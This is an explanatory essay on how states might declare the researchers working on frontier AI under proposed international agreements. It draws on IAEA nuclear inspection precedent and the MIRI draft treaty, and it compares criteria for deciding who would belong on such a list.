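# Declaring the people who work on frontier AI under an international agreement

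## What a personnel declaration is and what it is for

A personnel declaration is a list of people, or a count of them by category, that a state submits under an international agreement. The agreements considered here would limit the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The declaration would cover researchers and engineers whose projects fall under those limits. Each state would submit its declaration to a verifier, either an international body or another state, which would compare it with its other information.

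Personnel declarations for AI are still a proposal, and no known AI agreement in force requires them. The idea comes from a small literature on how governments could police a halt or a cap on AI development. Much of it is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that favors a halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty there, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, and concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Their draft provides for monitoring the employment of certain researchers, which would require some record of who they are. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that organizations and individuals with a significant risk of doing banned research would have to declare themselves. How declarations would work in practice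 is mostly unsettled, and the best guide is older practice in other fields, above all nuclear inspection.

### Why a state's own word is worth having

In arms control, a declaration is a formal statement by a state of what it has that a treaty covers, where it is, and how much there is. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare relevant activities to an inspectorate and open facility records during inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, runs a similar system to check that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons. Each state first submits an initial report on all nuclear material subject to inspection. This is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the state's agreement with the agency takes effect, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022). The agency uses the report to build an inventory, which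 it updates through later reports and its own inspections.

A declaration can be useful even from a government that nobody trusts, because a verifier can check whether its specific claims are true. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, attributes much of the nuclear system's success to comparing states' declarations with other evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares a state's reports with what the agency's inspectors collect, and compares both with outside material such as trade data, satellite images and scientific papers.

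A duty to declare also reduces what the verifier has to prove. Suppose inspectors find twelve engineers in an office park. If the agreement only bans certain work, the verifier must show that the twelve are doing that work, which may mean reading their code. If the agreement also requires the state to list everyone on a covered project (one subject to the agreement's limits or reporting duties), the verifier needs to show only that the project is covered and that the twelve are missing from the list. That is not trivial, but it is much easier to establish.

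In the standard nuclear case, North Korea's initial report did not match what IAEA inspectors found. In February 1993 the agency's board called for access to two more sites, which North Korea did not grant. On April 1 the board found that the agency could not rule out diversion of material to weapons, and it reported North Korea to the Security Council for non-compliance without anyone having to prove that a bomb existed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests the same treatment for AI. An agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and the other parties could presume that it hides a substantive one.

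The rule would need to tolerate some errors when applied to people, because an AI agreement that treated every clerical error as a breach would soon put every party in breach. Employers misspell names and send forms late, and a list of thousands will contain honest mistakes from the first day. The IAEA calls a mismatch between records, reports and observations a discrepancy, and many discrepancies turn out to have innocent causes. Only those that nobody can explain should count heavily against a state.

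### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors check that any declaration is correct, meaning its entries are true, and complete, meaning nothing that belongs on it is missing.

A personnel declaration can be accurate about everyone it lists and still be incomplete. For example, a state might declare 40 people on one covered project, all of whom exist, work where the list places them and hold the jobs it gives them. If six more people on a contractor's payroll do the same work in the same building and the state has not listed them, the declaration omits 6 of 46 people.

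Checking entries will not reveal the six omissions. If four of the 40 entries were false, a verifier who thoroughly checked 20 names drawn at random would catch at least one false entry about 95 percent of the time. But the verifier could check all 40 names without discovering that anyone was missing, unless one of the 40 happened to mention an omitted colleague. To test completeness, the verifier needs a source independent of the list, such as payroll or visa records, or a person willing to talk.

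Baker and colleagues divide the checking of AI chips in the same way. One task is to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing are what the operator claims, and the other is to confirm that there are no undeclared uses. The IAEA's own objectives split the second task again, into undeclared activity at a declared facility and undeclared activity anywhere else in the country. For staff, the first would be six contractors left off a known laboratory's declaration, and the second would be an entire laboratory that appears on no list. The missing contractors are easier to find, since the verifier at least knows where to look. The IAEA learned how serious the second problem can be in 1991, when its inspectors uncovered a hidden nuclear program in Iraq after two decades of mostly checking what states declared.

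### Why list people as well as chips and data centers

Most proposals for limiting AI start with hardware because frontier training runs need thousands of specialized chips, a handful of companies make those chips, and the largest data centers are hard to hide. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs) and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

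A fixed cap on training compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a system to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a system that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, since 3^4 is 81. After five years it would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the draft's lowest monitoring threshold. The draft therefore restricts research too. Research has no obvious physical footprint, so oversight focuses on the people who do it.

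*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much hardware AI research needs. Barnett cataloged 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, that went into two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. He then estimated the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. The original paper on the transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models, reported training on a single machine with eight chips of a 2016 type. According to Scher, Barnett found that about half of the innovations took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty would let anyone own twice that amount unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

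Barnett's figure covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts, and it excludes later training stages and the closed models of companies such as OpenAI. The hardware capacity used for new innovations was also roughly doubling each year. If the trend held, the median innovation in 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s, which are much harder to hide. Scher adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a group that wanted to reach the frontier would eventually have to come out of hiding and use larger clusters. But Barnett points out that researchers under a cap would economize and turn to ideas that need less hardware. The finding also comes from the group that is arguing for research restrictions, though the catalog is based on published papers and anyone can redo the estimates. On balance, it supports the modest claim that chip monitoring leaves a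 gap at the stage of small experiments, and nobody knows how much progress could be made there.

Declaring personnel could plausibly cover part of that gap because so few people can advance the frontier. Scher puts the number at thousands to tens of thousands, with tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure. The argument depends on humans still doing the research, and Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Once a model can run the experiments on its own, a covert project needs chips and a copy of the model, so a list of engineers constrains it far less.

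### What a verifier could do with the list

One use of a personnel declaration is to help the verifier choose whom to interview. The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for interviews with researchers who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighboring areas. (The draft counts both banned and monitored research as restricted; Scher's later paper uses the word only for banned research.) The state under inspection has a large say in who turns up unless the verifier has a list of staff. The verifier can use the list to pick two members of the same team, interview them separately and compare their accounts. Baker and colleagues rate interviews as simple and well precedented but of unclear effectiveness, because the results depend on how well people lie.

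The list also provides a way to contact staff, who need to know what the agreement forbids and where they can safely report a breach. Scher considers this outreach cheap and helpful to whistleblowing, but does not count it as verification. It might help a little with verification too, because an engineer who learns that everyone on a covered project must be listed could notice that she is missing. The verifier could not have found that omission by checking entries.

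Personnel declarations can also reveal movements of staff. If nine specialists in training models across scattered computers leave three companies in one spring and none appears at a new declared employer, the verifier has a reason to ask where they went. They may have joined a start-up in an unrelated field, taken parental leave, or gone to work on a secret project. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent. It was founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, and it relied more on jobs and salaries than on surveillance.

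The baseline declaration is the first full list of people, submitted when the agreement takes effect. It is the starting point for tracking people, as the initial report is for nuclear material. If a laboratory declares 46 people, then reports five arrivals and three departures, it should have 48. An inspector who counts 51 would have reason to ask about the other three. The comparison with nuclear material is limited, because people can resign or work from home.

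The list cannot show what the people on it are doing. An entry might correctly identify someone as a research engineer at a company that runs existing models for customers, which the draft treaty allows. The entry would still be accurate if that engineer spent evenings running banned experiments on eight rented chips. Evidence about the work itself has to come from other sources. Scher's catalog of 28 possible mechanisms includes automated review of an organization's code and full-time auditors inside the organization. A declaration helps direct those tools but does little without them.

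A personnel declaration that names people also carries risks that a chip inventory does not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use parts of their plan, including the tracking of researchers, for authoritarian ends, although they think the present course carries a greater danger of that kind. A foreign intelligence service could also use a full list of a country's best AI engineers to recruit them. These serious objections to collecting names are the main argument for declaring counts by category instead, although a count gives the verifier much less to check.

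### One entry, from employer to verifier

The following steps adapt nuclear practice to a fictional engineer, Ingrid Dahl, who writes software that spreads training runs across many chips. No treaty contains these steps.

Dahl's employer runs a covered project, one large enough to need approval under the agreement. Her role meets the agreement's criteria, so she is a covered person, someone the state must declare. The company's compliance office fills in an entry with her name, employer, project, role and start date, and sends it to the national authority, the domestic agency that collects entries from employers.

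The national authority checks that the form is complete, looks for duplicates and asks about anything strange, such as a project with a large computing budget and two staff. It then combines all employers' entries into one baseline declaration and submits it. After that, the declaring state is responsible for Dahl's entry. If the company lied, the other parties raise the matter with the state, which then deals with the company.

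Of the things a personnel declaration needs, only the verifier has no existing counterpart. Krawec argues that itemized inventories of data centers are a sound idea but not very feasible for now, because they would need a central body with the power to compel them. A list of staff would also need such a body, or an arrangement for states to check each other directly.

Suppose the verifier exists. It records Dahl, sends her the rules and the address of a reporting channel, and some months later picks her for an interview. Her entry is accurate, but she mentions that her team has five members, and the declaration lists only four. The verifier asks the national authority, which asks the company. The company replies that the fifth member is on loan from a university and that each employer assumed the other would list him. The university confirms this, the state adds him to the declaration, and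 the verifier closes the matter as a mistake. If the company had denied that he existed, the discrepancy would have remained unresolved, and the verifier would have had grounds to ask for access to the building.

The next year Dahl leaves to write scheduling software for hospitals. Her employer reports her departure, and the national authority sends an update notice, which reports that someone has joined, left or changed role. The agreement determines whether the verifier then stops monitoring her. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the verifier keep monitoring the employment of people who used to do restricted research, in which case her new job would also go into the record.

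## What draft AI agreements say about personnel

Draft limits on frontier AI contain far more about chips than about staff. Neither of the two draft treaties discussed below would make a state submit a list of its AI researchers. The closest provision is Article IX of the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It would allow monitoring of certain researchers' employment status but does not specify where their names would come from.

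### Early proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulating those trained with more than 10^21. The draft would require each state to report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities, but no article calls for a report on who works with that hardware.

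Miotti's draft deals with individuals as suspects and as informants. A state would have to tell the United Nations Security Council whenever it suspected an "individual or group" of building or trying to build a highly dangerous system. A personnel declaration, by contrast, would cover people because of their jobs and imply nothing about their conduct. The draft would also require civilian AI developers to report evidence of dangerous work or suspected breaches, and states to protect whistleblowers.

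Miotti had little need for a staff list because his draft does not restrict research as such. He expected better algorithms to make dangerous systems cheaper to train, so he proposed a yearly conference that could lower the thresholds. Lower thresholds help only while states can still find the smaller clusters they cover, a problem that led Scher and colleagues to restrict research as well. At first, nobody would have been able to receive a list either, since the parties promise only to negotiate over an international agency. Miotti took some of his principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit, and from another 2023 proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. He left the rules for investigators inside a country to a later protocol.

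Early work on verification treated staff mainly as witnesses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, looked at how one government could locate another's AI chips, check that known chips were not doing a large training run, and check that a model evaluation was genuine. The great majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of development. But they judged whistleblower programs and interviews, which have strong precedent, likely to be effective and useful for checking claims about models, development practices and chip production.

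Baker and colleagues are less sure how well interviews work. The human part of their six layers of verification consists of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering, and does not include a staff roster. If interviews rarely uncover anything, a list that helps a verifier choose whom to interview is much less useful.

Harack, Trager and colleagues begin their survey of verification components with personnel in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They separate controls on personnel from claims that depend on access to personnel, and discuss human inspectors under a third heading. A declaration of personnel could help verify either the controls or the claims. If an agreement limited who could work on a covered project, inspectors could compare the declared list with the people in the building. If a state claimed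 that a laboratory had dropped a project, inspectors could use the list to find people to ask.

The report's main proposals nevertheless concern chips. Harack and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to place under verifiable controls than data or algorithms, because it is physical. They think a few years of serious effort could make rules on data-center computing verifiable. They also meant their proposals to work even if developers learn to train large models across scattered small sites and algorithms improve quickly. Scher and colleagues expect chip monitoring to fall short under those conditions. This disagreement matters here because a verifier who can learn more from the chips has less reason to keep track of the researchers.

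### Article IX of the MIRI agreement

Article IX is meant to check compliance with Article VIII, which restricts research on four subjects: training methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, training spread across many locations so that it escapes monitoring, better ways of making AI chips, and better chip designs. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, is not restricted. The agreement's central staff, the Coalition Technical Body, would have a Research Controls division that sorts restricted work into "controlled" research, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" research, which may not.

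Each state would create or appoint a domestic agency with three duties. The first is to "maintain awareness of and relationships with" researchers and organizations working in areas close to restricted research, so that the agency can tell them where the limits are. Scher and colleagues point to the US Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which already do something like this for nuclear secrets. An agency that did the job well would soon have a long list of contacts, but the article does not require it to record that list or share it with anyone abroad.

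The second duty is to punish violations. Penalties would have to be proportionate and strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest states might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The agency's third duty is to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. If an engineer tuning a medical model accidentally found a way to cut the cost of training general-purpose systems by 90%, she would report it to the agency, which would contain the information and share the report with the Research Controls division. This is the only regular report that Article IX requires the national agency to pass on. It would identify some researchers to the verifier, but only those who had reported a discovery.

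The international part of the article is looser. The Research Controls division would develop ways to verify the research limits, which "could include but are not limited to" interviews, employment monitoring and embedded auditors. States would have to help carry out whatever the division chose. Under the existing wording, the division could therefore ask for a full list of staff, but it would not have to.

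The United States and China would interview former restricted researchers and people in neighboring areas, and the division would coordinate the interviews. The researcher's home state could oversee the conversation to guard against misconduct. Scher and colleagues compare this with the IAEA's 1997 Model Additional Protocol, under which inspectors looking for undeclared nuclear material may interview a site's operators.

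The employment provision covers the same two groups. It does not define "employment status", set a reporting interval, or specify who would collect the information. Read narrowly, it would mean knowing whether a former frontier researcher has a job, and with whom. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as the precedent for it, and they note that their own agreement might put technical experts out of work. So part of the purpose seems to be to identify people who have lost their livelihoods and might accept an offer from a secret project. For that, a verifier needs to know at least as much about people who have left the field as about those still in it.

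The United States and China would also supply auditors to work inside "selected high-risk organizations", such as projects that are hard to tell apart from restricted research and organizations that used to do AI research. Auditors would see who comes to work each day, so they would be the most likely of everyone employed under the article to notice a worker missing from a declaration.

The results would go into reports for the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, which at first would consist of only the United States and China. The reports should keep "as much sensitive information confidential as possible". Scher and colleagues mention as a model the intelligence services' rule that nobody passes on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. Article X makes this confidentiality hard to maintain, because it requires the technical body to give the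 United States and China everything it receives or produces, including declarations and registers, and forbids it to "filter or withhold" any of this. The article also has each of the two countries run its own verification effort in addition to its existing intelligence services. If Britain or South Korea submitted a list of its AI engineers, the United States and China would both get the names.

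The draft is much more specific about chips. Article V requires a register of every cluster above the monitoring limit, listing the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. It also sets deadlines for submitting and updating the register. The draft does not require a register of people. Scher and colleagues observe that declaring assets of concern is often a first step in restrictive treaties, but they do not extend the argument to researchers. Their examples are the inventories of warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the exchange of data on strategic weapons under the 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

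### A second version of the same text

The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Much of the wording is identical, but differences in this version's *Article IX* and the institutions around it affect who would hold information about researchers, and how much they would hold.

| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
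|---|---|---|
| Central body | Coalition Technical Body | International Superintelligence Agency |
| Executive Council | United States and China at first | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Who interviews researchers | United States and China | The international agency |
| Can the home state oversee interviews? | Yes | No provision |
| What monitoring covers | Employment status | Employment status and whereabouts |
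| Who supplies auditors | United States and China | The international agency |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Consensus of the council | Majority of the council |

"Whereabouts" is a large addition. An employer can confirm someone's employment status from its payroll, and the answer may stay the same for years. A government would need travel records, location data or a duty to report movements to know where that person is. This information could expose an engineer who is employed by a company that makes scheduling software but spends three weeks of every month at an undeclared laboratory. Her employment record would look ordinary. But the monitoring would apply to everyone in the two groups, including people in neighboring fields who have never done restricted research, and most of them would only be commuting to work.

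The choice of interviewer involves a different tradeoff. The United States might well hesitate to let Chinese officials question its best AI engineers, because the officials could use the interviews to recruit them or learn trade secrets, and China would have the same worry about American officials. Using interviewers from an international agency would ease this worry a little, although they would come from member states too. But Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on verification based on their own analysis, and a government will usually trust its own interviewer's notes more than someone else's summary.

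Home-state oversight of the interview protects the researcher from being bullied by a foreign official, but it also means that her own government may hear what she says. An engineer who knows about a secret state project therefore has a strong reason to keep quiet. In both versions, Article X gives her other options, including anonymous reporting channels, a ban on retaliation, and asylum for her and her family. These seem more promising than the interview for uncovering a state-run violation.

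The voting rules would matter if someone found an omission in a staff list. In both versions, a state with a concern would notify the other state, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the complaining state could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council would have to approve the visit by consensus, so while the United States and China were its only members, either could block an inspection of its own territory. In the website version, a majority of 15 could approve one over the objections of the state concerned. If the council found a violation, the remedies would range from extra monitoring to sanctions, and it could recommend that states take protective action, possibly including military force. An agreement that added a staff list would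 have to make clear which mistakes could start that process.

The website version also restricts more research. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capabilities or efficiency, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues limit the restriction to methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing required. Under the wider definition, more people would be doing restricted research or working alongside it.

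### Researchers who declare themselves

Scher comes closer to a personnel declaration. He expects high-risk organizations and individuals to "declare themselves to the verification authorities" and accept monitoring. He counts them as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles banned research, or if they have the expertise and resources to do banned research. He gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of such organizations. He does not specify a form, a deadline or a test for deciding which individuals are high-risk.

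A state is responsible for its personnel declaration. Under Scher's arrangement, the organization or the researcher registers directly with the verifier. If an engineer failed to register, she would be in breach, and her government could claim that it did not know about her. An agreement could combine the two approaches by having people register with the national authority and the state vouch for the result. The government could then no longer claim ignorance, but it would control what the verifier sees.

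Scher sorts his 28 verification mechanisms into four groups: eight for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared high-risk organizations, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for stopping the spread of dangerous models and methods. Self-declaration is not one of the 28, but the second group depends on it.

Several of those twelve would be hard to operate without names. One is monitoring software on the work devices of high-risk researchers, overseen by inspectors. Another requires these researchers to work in secure rooms without personal phones. A third is a periodic statement, signed by perhaps five or more employees from different divisions, that no banned research is going on or planned. Scher considers these statements cheap but useless against a highly competent adversary. An inspector would at least want to know that the signatories exist and work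 in different divisions, which would require some kind of staff record.

Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by roughly weighing their advantages and disadvantages. Among the twelve, automated review of an organization's code comes first, followed by embedded auditors and then employee-monitoring software. The secure rooms are last. He prefers methods that examine the work and call in a human only when something looks wrong, partly because they can protect privacy by default. A staff list would support this kind of monitoring by helping inspectors confirm that they are reviewing everybody's code.

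The eight mechanisms for covert projects depend much less on declarations, because a covert project will not declare anything. Whistleblowers and intelligence gathering come first, and the others include search warrants, sting operations, and polygraphs. Scher would use polygraphs only as an extra layer, because scientists have not established that they work for screening. A list would still help a foreign service gather intelligence on known high-risk people. Scher suggests, for example, using financial records to detect hiring or the rental of AI chips. A service that starts with 10,000 declared names has a much smaller search than one that starts with every software engineer in the country. The smaller search would help verification, but a government would fear handing over the list for the same reason.

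Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, an established company that generally obeys the law, and a rogue academic or small group with few resources. Self-declaration works best on the established company, which is well known and has much to lose. The academic may not register, and the state project would have its government's help in avoiding registration.

### Whether an agreement should add a list

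The best argument for adding a list to the MIRI agreement is that Article IX already depends on knowing people's names. Without a declaration, each government would rely on what its own agencies knew. The United States and China could probably put together decent lists of each other's researchers. Most other countries could not, and they would miss people who do not publish or attend conferences, including the staff of a secret project.

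A declaration would also spare the verifier from having to prove what unlisted staff were working on. Scher makes a similar point about registering research plans before work begins. If everyone must register, a banned project means either that the authorities misjudged a plan or that someone bypassed registration, which is itself a serious violation. The draft would protect a person who revealed unlisted staff, because Article X lists "falsification of declarations" among the violations that a whistleblower may report.

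One practical objection is that the group to be listed would keep changing even if nobody changed jobs. The Director-General of the technical body could redraw the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change would stand for thirty days before the council had to approve it. A state's complete list could therefore become incomplete within a day. If the council then rejected the change, the people added in the meantime would have handed over their details unnecessarily. A workable rule would need a grace period for updating lists, and probably a duty to delete such entries.

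Work across borders would also complicate declarations. Scher and colleagues describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second country to operate chips in a third. Their draft makes each state responsible for the part within its jurisdiction. That is sensible for a ban, but a list of personnel could end up with three entries for the same employee, or none if each state assumed that another had declared her.

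Scher and colleagues suggest that for chip design and manufacturing, monitoring companies might be cheaper than monitoring people, since a few rogue engineers could hardly build their own chip factory. But a few people with ordinary hardware might make progress on algorithms, and Scher and colleagues accept that intelligence agencies could miss such a group. This suggests listing algorithm researchers individually and covering chip engineers through their employers.

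A list would also contain mostly people who had given up the work. Scher guesses that if banned research became a crime, total effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe that the authorities will enforce the ban. If he is even roughly right, a verifier would be tracking thousands of former researchers to find a handful who had carried on. That could still be worthwhile, because the handful would need experienced colleagues, who would be on the list, but it would burden everyone else on it.

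As AI systems take over more of the research, the balance also shifts toward monitoring them rather than people. Scher notes that intensive monitoring raises fewer moral and legal objections when applied to AI systems than to people, although AI systems are much easier to copy and hide. A government that could see what the models on its monitored chips were doing would have less reason to question engineers about their movements, but it still could not see what was running on undiscovered chips.

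Together, these arguments favor a fairly narrow list. It would make most sense for organizations that have already declared themselves and have auditors inside, because the auditors could check the entries and notice gaps. The case for listing every qualified person in a country is much weaker. Such a list would greatly reduce privacy, and a state determined to run a secret project would leave its key people off it.

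### How an agreement could come about

Scher and colleagues sketched a hypothetical path to their agreement in stages, because the political will for it is missing. The first stage would build on a 2024 agreement between the United States and China that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. The two countries would jointly promise not to use AI for certain purposes, including first strikes by AI-driven cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Each would start tracking its own AI hardware and research and make "limited declarations" of the data. Scher and colleagues don't specify what the declarations would contain, but the research data could include who does the research.

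In the second stage, the two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover what the systems can do, what hardware they need, and where the data centers are, but would leave out model weights and algorithms. The list of contents does not mention staff. Negotiations on research limits and how to verify them would come in the third stage, and Article IX would take effect with the rest of the agreement in the fourth.

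MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement answers the objection that governments lack the will to adopt it. It argues that people could have said the same about many policies until shortly before governments adopted them, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change matters quickly. That is true of some treaties, but others never got past the drafting stage.

The stages would bring hardware under disclosure early and staff only at the end, perhaps years after the first talks. A state that meant to cheat could use that time to move a team off public payrolls and stop its members from publishing, so the baseline declaration would omit them. Scher and colleagues recommend that states use their intelligence services before the agreement takes effect to establish what chips the others have. Governments could do the same for people, and much of the work would need no spying. Several AI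 companies already publish technical reports that name hundreds of contributors, which anyone can save.

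## Which roles and skills would put someone on the list

Companies that publish lists of contributors decide for themselves who counts. An agreement would need the same rule for every state, clear enough for a national authority to apply and a verifier to check. No draft agreement contains one. The closest is Scher's description of high-risk researchers, which covers people who either do work similar to banned research or have relevant expertise. A former head of pretraining who now teaches physics would meet only the expertise criterion.

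A rule could select people by employer, role, access to systems, or skills and track record. The choice greatly affects the length of the list. Tarnwell, an invented developer, has 900 employees, 400 of them technical, and trains models under the agreement's monitoring. Another 105 people work or used to work on its models but are not on its payroll: 30 contractors who write training code, 20 technicians who maintain its chips in a cloud company's data center, 10 university collaborators, and 45 former employees who left in the past three years.

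Suppose the employer criterion covers all of Tarnwell's technical staff. The role criterion covers anyone who works on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) or training infrastructure, or who leads research. The access criterion covers anyone who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), read its training code or run jobs on its main cluster. The skill criterion covers anyone who is a named author of a paper or technical report on a frontier model from the past five years. The table shows how many people in each group meet each criterion.

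| Group at Tarnwell (invented) | People | Employer | Role | Access | Skill or record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and research leads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| Training infrastructure engineers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Safety researchers | 40 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Product engineers | 130 | 130 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Security, IT and data engineers | 80 | 80 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Contractors writing training code | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 5 |
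| Data-center technicians | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| University collaborators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Former employees | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 505 | 400 | 180 | 335 | 185 |

A state that listed people by role would declare 180. Adding everyone with access would bring the list to 335, adding the rest of the technical staff to 455, and adding people with a publication record to 495, which would leave out only ten former employees who never published. Only 95 people meet all four criteria, and a verifier would probably want to start with them.

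### Strengths and weaknesses of each criterion

Under an employer criterion, the agreement names companies and each state declares all their technical staff. This criterion is the easiest to check, because payroll records show whom a company employs. At Tarnwell it would list 120 people who cannot get into the training systems, such as the engineers who build its phone app, and miss the 30 contractors who write its training code. It would also miss everyone at companies the agreement does not name.

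A state could argue that a data analyst or an IT manager is not technical staff. It could also dispute which parts of a company count. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, credits "over 3000 individuals across Google", including operations staff. An agreement that named Google would have to specify whether it covered one laboratory, everyone who worked on Gemini, or the whole corporation.

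A role criterion covers anyone who does certain work, whoever pays them. At Tarnwell, it produces the shortest list and includes the contractors. Job titles are not enough to apply it, because some AI companies give most of their researchers and engineers the same title. But companies can describe the work more precisely. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits people with roles such as "Reward model lead" and "Data collection engineering co-lead".

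Disputes over roles would mostly concern people who split their time among several kinds of work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) credits Meta's staff by time spent. Core contributors worked on the model for at least two-thirds of the project's duration, and other contributors for at least a fifth. An agreement could similarly cover anyone who spent at least a fifth of the past year in a listed role. A state could still claim that an engineer had spent only 15 percent, and the company's own records might be the only evidence.

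If a state declares counts instead of names, people with several roles may also be counted more than once. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists the contributors to a set of open models by workstream. Three of the workstreams, all on training data, have 11, 17 and 30 names. Those 58 entries cover only 35 people, seven of whom appear in all three. A state that added up role counts with this much overlap would overstate its workforce by about two-thirds.

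An access criterion would list people by what they are permitted to access, much as a nuclear site registers the people it lets in. Tarnwell's login and badge systems would already record most of the 335 people, so the company would be unlikely to leave someone off by accident. The criterion misses people who have lost their access and people who never needed it, such as a theorist who works out a cheaper training method and tests it on eight rented chips.

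An agreement could reasonably require states to list everyone who can open a developer's training code, even people whose access means little in practice. Suppose a developer keeps the code in a shared folder that every employee can open, including the receptionist. A state might object that listing her is absurd, but the company could take her off the list by locking the folder, which would also make the code harder to steal.

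A skill or record criterion covers people because of what they know or have done. Of the four criteria, only this one reaches people outside the main employers and projects. Scher and colleagues rely on it in their draft, where they propose monitoring anyone who used to do restricted research. At Tarnwell it would add 40 outsiders whom no other criterion covers, but it would miss 80 of the 180 people in listed roles because they have never published.

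Authorship is also poor evidence of skill. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives a single alphabetical list of contributors to two OpenAI models that includes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Names can be unreliable too. *Seed1.8 Model Card* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists some authors under aliases that they use inside their company, and *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives only initials and a surname for several people. A state could argue that an author only managed the budget, or that a "J. Yang" on a report is a different J. Yang, and the verifier would struggle to prove otherwise.

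Role and access are probably the best criteria to combine. The national authority would list people by role, and the verifier would compare the list with access records. At Tarnwell, 155 people have access without a listed role. Most of them would have an obvious reason for it, such as fixing broken machines, and the verifier could ask about the rest. The state could also start with the research leads and work downward, as Hans Blix, the chief United Nations weapons inspector, asked Iraq to do in 2002.

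### How many people each criterion covers worldwide

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes rough estimates of how many people might matter, from a few hundred to tens of millions. The estimates measure very different things, so they give an idea of how long a worldwide list would be under different criteria.

Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is roughly the group an employer criterion would cover. They added up the people credited for six models and got 2,708: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3, and 168 for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They raised the figure to 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI publish too little to count, and other companies may have enough talent to matter.

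Nearly half of the 5,000 estimate is therefore an allowance for companies that nobody counted. The rest depends heavily on the figure used for Google. Replacing the Gemini 1.5 figure with the one for Gemini 2.5 would bring the total for the six models to more than 4,500 people before any allowance. The estimate is still useful as an order of magnitude, and a list of that length would be manageable, but honest declarations need not add up to 5,000.

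Scher and colleagues also report a common belief that a much smaller group, likely in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Their evidence is a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. Luan said there were "sub-150" people to whom he would give "a giant dollar amount of compute" to build a frontier system. These are the people a verifier would most like to know about. But the number is one executive's judgment about whom he would trust. A government could not apply that judgment as a rule, and another executive would probably name different people.

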